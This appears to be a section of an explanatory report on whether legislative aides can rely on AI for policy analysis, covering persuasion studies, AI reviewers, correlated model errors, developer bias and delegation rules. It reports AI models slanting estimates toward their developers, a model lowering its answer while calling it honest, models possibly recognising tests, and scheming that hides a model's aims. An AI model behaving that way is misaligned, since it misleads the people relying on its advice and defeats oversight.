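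Newer models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

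AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable, and the share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' belief that the persuader had lied or made things up.

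A reviewer who finds a memo convincing has only very weak evidence that it is accurate. Long memos are a particular risk because a memo with 37 claims is probably more persuasive than one with 12 and takes about three times as long to check. The aide can reduce this risk by asking for fewer claims, each with a source.

But the experiments don't show that AI can persuade a professional to dismiss an error she has found. The participants were survey volunteers in chats that typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody asked them to verify anything. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, which the aide wouldn't do. AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less). AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, although a legislator may have to vote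 before it fades.

### A second model as reviewer

AI reviewers can match good human ones at finding problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged whether 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals were correct, significant and well supported. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

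The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. They often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods, lost track of long documents or exaggerated minor issues. Someone has to separate these criticisms from the good ones. The scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes each. At that rate, an expert would need about three hours to assess an AI review with 20 criticisms.

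An error flagged by an AI reviewer is stronger evidence of a problem than a clean review is of accuracy. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83.2%) that an AI checker had flagged in published papers. They considered about a third of those mistakes substantive. But when the team planted 90 mistakes, the checker found only 60% of them. It did worst on cross-references, finding 53.8%, so it is better to check those with dedicated software.

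Omissions are the hardest errors for AI reviewers to find. Fox and colleagues started with accurate notes of medical consultations, made flawed copies, and checked whether AI judges scored each copy lower than the original. Across eight designs, the judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the copy contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, and guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes didn't solve the problem.

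It helped more to have the model list the facts in the consultation transcript first, then look for each one in the note. The better-performing version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The aide could adapt it by asking a model to list the policy options, affected groups and likely objections before giving it the memo, then having it check the memo for each. That might catch an omission like the airbags-only option in the State Farm case. But the method will probably work less well for her, because a transcript contains everything the note should cover and no policy question comes with a source that complete.

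AI can also help human reviewers without replacing them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant pointed reviewers to the passages relevant to each legal requirement. Their accuracy improved by 6.0%, and they spent over 25% less time per requirement. This is encouraging for legal review, much of which consists of similarly narrow questions.

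In debate, a more ambitious approach, two models argue opposite sides, and a human judge ideally has to settle only the point on which the whole argument depends. A model arguing against the incident duty might well bring up the open-investigation loophole. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of the points will still require difficult judgment, and that existing methods have no good way to combine evidence that rests on shared assumptions. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the judge may also favour whichever side makes more claims, though strict length limits would help. No one seems to have measured yet how much debate improves the review of policy analysis.

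### Why a second opinion may add little

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of errors. If two reviewers work independently, both miss an error $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of the time, so together they catch 91%.

Now suppose that 20% of errors fall in a blind spot that all the reviewers share. For each reviewer to catch 70% overall, she must catch 87.5% of the errors outside it. The chance that two reviewers both miss an error is then

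$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^2 \approx 21\%$$

so they catch only 79%.

| Number of reviewers | Errors caught if independent | Errors caught with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 80% |

Shared blind spots also make agreement between reviewers less reassuring. Say a memo has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and reviewers never raise false alarms. If one reviewer approves it, the chance of an error falls to 11%. If a second also approves it, the chance falls to 4% if the reviewers are independent, but only to 8% if they share the blind spot. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI creates false confidence.

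Models from different developers share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer.

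Models' errors can overlap even more on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had the correct answer. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to call a lawyer, though 15 models may disagree too often for this to be practical.

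Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the people answered different questions, and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction. Still, the aide shouldn't treat three similar AI forecasts as independent.

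She would probably gain more by combining an AI reviewer with a person. In the study of journal reviews, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in only 3%. (The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, so they may have converged on the most prominent issues.)

### Do models favour their own developers?

If all models slant their advice in the same direction, that slant is a blind spot too. AI companies have a large financial stake in AI regulation, so it matters whether their models favour the companies' interests.

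In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored partiality from 0 (even-handed) to 1 (entirely favourable to the model's own developer and entirely unfavourable to the others).

| Developer | Estimated partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
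| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No evidence of partiality |

The effects are small on this scale, but a model that scored close to 1 would be so obviously biased that few people would use it. For the four developers whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial. This could be real progress, or the newer models may have been better at recognising a test.

Models can also slant numerical estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The biases were often small, and the team developed most of its tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of developers.

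Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the slant. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good cause if the answer was below 40 million. In the summary of the model's reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, with repeated descriptions of the estimates as honest.

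The slant may also depend on which company the model is told it comes from. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated their own company with "good" more strongly than they did rival companies. When researchers gave them another identity, they favored that identity's company instead, even if it was fictitious.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that political lean varies by developer and topic, because companies have different goals and some answers could hurt them more than others. A model that looks neutral on average could therefore still be politically biased on the one issue the aide cares about. She can test for this by submitting the same bill twice, once with a Democratic sponsor and once with a Republican one, and comparing the assessments.

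No study seems to have directly tested whether models slant their advice on AI regulation towards their developers. The closest evidence comes from one of Finke and Casper's 25 prompts, which asks whether a news story about a company is a reason to regulate it more. In one answer, a DeepSeek model rejected more regulation of DeepSeek after OpenAI accused it of improperly harvesting data. The researchers chose that answer as an extreme example, so it doesn't show what is typical.

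Comparing models from different developers could miss the slant that matters most for the incident bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would all have to obey the 72-hour duty, so their models might all overstate its burden. The aide could instead ask one model to estimate the burden of the same duty on AI developers and on chemical companies. She would need to ask each question perhaps 20 times, because a model's answers vary. She would then need to ask someone who knows both industries whether a real difference between them explains any gap between the estimates.

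## What rules and proposals exist for delegating policy work to AI?

Even if the aide's AI system did well on every test so far, the legislator would still have to decide which parts of the memo to leave to it. Proposals for dividing such work between people and AI differ on where to start and which decisions people must keep. Governments and courts have begun to write rules, most of which let people use AI but hold them responsible for the result.

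### The case for using AI

In *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, claims only that AI can help by "more than zero".

His first reason is that AI companies already use AI for safety and security, for example to watch for misuse and to give feedback to other models during training. OpenAI's security staff have also used ChatGPT to translate and summarise material from disinformation campaigns. These uses show that AI can do some governance tasks, though a person can check a translation or a flagged account much more easily than a three-year forecast.

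He also points out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a new model can run huge numbers of copies of older models to check it for signs of danger. People can also run one model thousands of times on a single problem. The aide could ask for a thousand attempts to evade the incident duty, since she can quickly check any loophole they reveal. But a thousand answers on whether the duty is worth its burden would be little better than one, because they would share the same blind spots. Extra computing power helps mainly when people can recognise a good answer. Brundage adds that it helps only if a sizable share of the world's computing power goes to this kind of work.

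Brundage's last reason is that AI could improve human decisions by advising officials, simulating how people would react to a policy, or mediating between opponents. Suppose developers would accept a reporting deadline of four days or more, and a victims' group would accept five days or fewer, but neither wants to admit this in public. A mediator AI that received both positions in confidence could suggest four and a half days. Both sides would need to be sure that the mediator was fair and wouldn't leak their positions, and Brundage suggests that each could use its own AI to scrutinise it first.

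He calls these uses "quite speculative". People still make the decisions in these uses, so his argument supports getting help from AI much more than delegating decisions to it.

### Treating AI like a government agency

Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) argues that delegating to AI raises a similar problem, and draws five lessons from American administrative law.

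| Lesson | With agencies | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balance expertise and control | Too much interference wastes an agency's expertise, and too little lets it drift from its purpose | Oversight has to allow useful work while catching drift |
| Limit what you delegate | Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" and be explicit about major questions | People give specific instructions and keep some decisions |
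| Require a process | Agencies must consider the evidence and give their true reasons | AI gives its reasons, and people monitor its reasoning |
| Involve the public | People can comment on a proposed rule | AI has to take people's comments into account and answer them |
| Accept help from experts | Congress can't do every agency's job | People use AI where it is more competent |

How much to delegate depends on the decision. Caputo suggests that AI could research and propose thresholds for when a company must evaluate a model's risks, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. AI could have more freedom to allocate red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), with people approving only very large changes to the allocation. For the most serious matters, such as critical risk thresholds or autonomous AI in the military, people might have to design the rules themselves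 or closely supervise an AI that does.

The idea of an intelligible principle is useful for the incident bill. The instruction "Propose the shortest deadline that 90% of developers can meet without hiring anyone" contains a principle, while "Choose the best deadline" does not, and the aide can check the answer by asking developers. The 90% figure is a value judgment, and the legislator should choose it herself, because someone more worried about injured workers might have written 50%.

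The requirement that Congress give an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power is a weak legal limit. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for lacking one since the 1930s, so an equivalent rule for AI would need to be stricter to restrain anyone.

The requirement to give true reasons is also harder to enforce with AI. The model in the giraffe test slanted its estimates while calling them honest. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, will eventually let people learn more about an AI's reasons than they can about an official's. If it does, the third lesson would work better for AI than for agencies. For now, the aide should check the reasons against the evidence instead of treating them as a record of how the system reached its answer.

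Agencies also follow their procedures partly because someone can sue them and a judge can overturn their rules. A company that lets AI set its internal risk thresholds may face no such challenge. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and leaves it to later work to set precise rules for when to delegate.

### Starting with work that people can test

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more specific about the order in which to hand work over. He distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. To judge a physics textbook, for example, you could work through its claims or look at its authors' reputations and the peer review.

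People usually mix the two. In one of his examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Officials who trusted the plausible references in South Africa's withdrawn draft policy similarly misjudged the process that produced them.

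The aide evaluates the output when she checks the memo against the statute. She evaluates the process when she asks how the system did on earlier bills, or gives it the same bill with a sponsor from a different party. Evaluating the process can be easier with AI than with people, because a model can take 500 tests overnight and a think tank would not agree to that many. But the results may not apply once the developer updates the model. A model might also recognise the tests and behave differently on real work.

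Carlsmith groups fields by how people evaluate their results. In some fields, people check whether a number goes up, such as a model's score on a benchmark. In ordinary science, they use experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they can only think and argue about an answer. He would first automate the parts of alignment research that people can test by experiment or formal methods, then use the automated researchers to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual parts.

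One method sorts problems by difficulty. Suppose people can check answers at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how it would do on level 3. They could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them, or test policy advice in a simulated civilisation where they can see what each policy does.

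Governance work has a partly comparable first step. A drafting office could automate checks of citations, cross-references and sums now, since people can verify the results. It could then make the test on old bills the middle step of its own ladder:

| Level | Task | How to check the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find broken cross-references | Read the statute |
| 2 | Find loopholes in old bills | Compare with loopholes that later came to light |
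| 3 | Find loopholes in a new bill | No complete answer exists yet |

If a model trained on level 1 also found most of the known loopholes at level 2, the office would have some reason to trust it at level 3.

This ladder is less powerful than Carlsmith's. Many alignment experiments run at computer speed, while a law's effects take years to appear. Automated alignment research also studies AI systems themselves, so it can directly improve methods for evaluating AI, whereas automated citation checks save time but reveal little about how to evaluate a feasibility judgment. Better methods for evaluating governance work would probably have to come from alignment research. No ladder of this kind can show how to evaluate the memo's last line, because even at level 3 there is no correct answer about how to weigh the values.

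Carlsmith is less worried about evaluation in other uses of AI for safety, and gives forecasting as an example. His view fits forecasts that resolve quickly better than forecasts of a law's effects. He also warns that good test results would be misleading if a model were scheming, which means hiding its real aims to gain power. People would then depend on strong checks of the output, which exist for citations but not for most political judgments.

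### Who has to own the choice?

One argument for keeping delegation narrow doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. Suppose the AI system correctly calculates that the incident duty will cost developers $6 million a year and prevent three serious injuries. If those were the only effects, the state would be imposing costs of

$$\frac{\$6\text{ million}}{3} = \$2\text{ million}$$

for each injury it prevents. AI can do this calculation and compare the result with other safety laws. Whether the price is worth paying is a decision about what some people should give up for others. Voters can demand an explanation from the legislator and remove her if they dislike it. They can't remove a language model, and its developer doesn't answer to them either. Caputo raises a similar concern, warning that delegation may undermine the legitimacy of governance.

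But officials already rely on advisers. A legislator who votes on hundreds of bills can't study them all, so she often follows her staff or her party. Caputo's last lesson is that relying on others' expertise isn't always a bad idea. If a legislator can follow an aide who spent an afternoon on the subject, it seems odd to forbid her from following a better-informed AI.

This reply is convincing for the analysis. It even justifies letting AI draft a recommendation, because nobody thinks a legislator shirks her duty when an aide drafts one. It is less convincing for the choice itself. A legislator picks her aides partly for shared priorities and can fire one who misleads her. Her colleagues also have different aides, whereas if 100 legislators ask the same model, its view of how much burden is acceptable could influence 100 votes. Party leaders also influence many votes, but they have to keep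 the support of their members and voters.

The legislator therefore has to do more than sign to take responsibility for the choice, but she doesn't have to redo the analysis. She should be able to explain what the duty sacrifices, why she accepts that, and what would change her mind. The aide can help by replacing the memo's last line with the $2 million figure and the best case for each side. Most of that text can be checked, and the legislator must judge the rest.

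### Rules for officials

Staff guidance from Australia's Department of Finance roughly follows this division. People must make the final decisions, and staff must disclose AI use when it significantly influences a decision, including through policy advice. They must also disclose it if no subject expert has reviewed the content or if readers could reasonably mistake it for human work. The department released the guidance under freedom of information law. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes drafts from March and April, so the wording may have changed since.

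Staff don't have to disclose using AI for routine drafting or summarising if a colleague reviews and approves the final text. This exemption avoids unnecessary notices, but a summary can influence a decision. An official might consider an AI summary of public comments routine because she doesn't know that it left out an important objection. A safer rule would require disclosure whenever a decision-maker relies on the summary instead of the original comments.

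Ireland has a stricter rule for answers to journalists and to TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. According to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, civil servants can use certain AI tools but must not generate these answers with them. The rule makes sense if parliamentary questions are meant to make a department account for itself, since even an accurate AI answer might not come from anyone who can defend it. The departments say they comply, but their own denials are weak evidence, particularly when AI text is hard to detect.

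British draft guidance tells staff to check AI output and reminds them that they are responsible for any content or decision that uses it, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*. At under 600 words, the guidance has little room to explain what counts as a sufficient check. The US Transportation Department's policy has the same gap. An office could fill it by having the person who signs off list the checks done, for example "looked up all 67 references, read 10 in full", so that someone else could repeat a few of them.

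### Rules for consultants

Governments also buy policy analysis from consultancies, which may have no reason to mention that they saved time with AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), Deloitte produced an A$439,000 report for Australia's employment department with many AI-generated errors. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the department wouldn't disclose the amount and said the report's substance and recommendations stood. One critic objected that Deloitte had not originally disclosed its method.

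A refund gives a large firm little incentive to check its work. Deloitte had won contracts worth almost A$25 million from that department since 2021, so even a full refund of A$439,000 would be less than 2% of the total. Losing future work would matter far more, and in December 2025 Australia's Department of Finance was reviewing whether Deloitte should stay on its list of approved suppliers.

A refund also requires someone to find the errors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a second case, in which a Deloitte report on Canadian healthcare cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. AI allegedly produced them, but a client could require a source check without establishing who or what invented the studies.

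Australia had already published model contract clauses in March 2025 for sellers that might use AI in their services, according to AGS's *Legal update no327*. Buyers could choose whether to use them. The plan in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Trust* would go further by requiring suppliers on two government-wide panels, including the one for management advice, to declare any planned AI use when they quote for work. New contract clauses would make consultants fully responsible for what they deliver, whether or not they used AI. The agency's *Appendix A* set deadlines of late 2025 for the panels and early 2026 for the contracts, but these deadlines aren't evidence that consultants now comply.

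Declaring AI use in the quote gives the buyer a chance to ask for source checks and set a price for them. The buyer also needs a second declaration on delivery, because a consultant may decide to use a chatbot after quoting.

The United States, by contrast, has narrowed a proposed disclosure rule. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed that contractors disclose all AI systems they use in performing a contract, according to Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026). After criticism from industry, the GSA limited the final clause to cases where the government is buying AI. The clause doesn't cover AI that contractors use internally unless a contracting officer decides otherwise, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*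 (2026) gives the clause's effective date as 19 October 2026.

The clause would usually not cover a consultancy that uses its own chatbot to write a policy report. Its main purpose is to protect government data, and requiring contractors to disclose every AI tool in every contract would have been a heavy burden for that purpose. But American agencies must then decide, contract by contract, whether to ask consultants how they wrote their advice.

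Think tanks face even fewer outside constraints when they publish without a client, because nobody outside has to accept the work. No binding rule on AI use seems to cover them as a group, so readers depend on each organisation's own standards.

### Rules for courts

Courts have thought more carefully about why different documents need different rules. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, published 15 recommendations on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). They are proposals, and most would need changes to court rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) describes three different standards:

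| Author | Proposed rule on AI |
|---|---|
| Witness of fact | Declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance |
| Expert | Declare any AI use that did, with enough detail for others to scrutinise it |
| Lawyer making arguments | No declaration, but a named professional takes responsibility |

A witness should report what she remembers, so even an accurate rewrite can spoil her evidence. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee whose AI assistant turns notes on a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might choose which events to emphasise or make one event sound like the cause of another, and proofreading wouldn't fix that. An expert's method matters because the other side has to test it. A lawyer's argument is open to inspection, so the court mainly needs to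 know who is responsible for it.

This division would suit policy work quite well. An injured worker's comment on the incident bill is like a witness statement, and legislators should want it in the worker's own words. The memo's forecast is like expert evidence, so the aide should disclose the model, the prompt and the data. The case for the bill is like a lawyer's argument, and the legislator can put her name to it. One difference is that many people need help with writing to comment on a bill, so a ban on AI assistance would silence some of the people the legislator most needs to hear from.

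Lawyers already have a duty to check what they file, and some break it. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports on lawyers and people representing themselves who submitted AI hallucinations, most often from chatbots. The cases courts catch don't show how many people comply. But the people who filed these briefs knew that an opponent and a judge would read them. An official writing an internal memo has neither reader, so she may well be more tempted to skip the checks.

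### Transparency, inclusivity and accountability

The Global Data Barometer, an index of how governments manage and share data, offers a way to compare these rules. A mid-2025 pilot tested whether AI could take over some of the work of the Barometer's experts. It assessed how this would affect whether readers can see how an assessment was made, whether the evidence includes a wide range of sources and people, and whether someone is accountable for the result.

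Given the texts of data protection laws from 34 countries, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' answers about 62% of the time. It did better when one clause contained the answer than when the answer required inference. Some mismatches were the experts' mistakes, so the mismatch rate isn't the model's error rate. In a case study of Brazil, research agents had to find the evidence themselves. Their answers differed from the experts' on 2 of 12 questions about data protection, but on 17 of 25 about land ownership data, which is often scattered across several systems. On one indicator, an agent cited a button's label as proof that people could download data in bulk, though it couldn't press the button to check.

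These tools are now over a year old, and newer agents can often operate a website. The three criteria have aged better.

| Rule or proposal | Transparency | Inclusivity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian staff guidance | Disclose significant influence on advice | Consider inclusion from the start | People make final decisions |
| Australian plan for consultants | Declare planned AI use in quotes | No specific duty | Consultants stay fully responsible |
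| British draft staff guidance | No clear disclosure duty | Check that groups get fair treatment | Staff answer for content and decisions |
| Proposals for English and Welsh courts | Experts declare substantive AI use | Witnesses' evidence stays in their own words | A named lawyer answers for each document |

Accountability gets the most attention, probably because a rule can assign it in one sentence, and inclusivity gets the least. A memo on the incident duty could disclose its AI use, name a responsible official, and still rely entirely on sources from large developers, because they publish the most. None of these rules would require the official to ask a small developer or an injured worker what the memo had missed.

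The Barometer's own method has a stronger safeguard. Its first edition relied on more than 100 national researchers, and the Barometer publishes the evidence behind every answer so that others can challenge it. The pilot led to a proposal in which AI agents would keep a shared collection of evidence up to date, while local experts would add to it and settle the difficult cases. Nobody has yet tested whether this arrangement is cheaper or more accurate, and it would still need the local experts, who are the expensive part of the current system.
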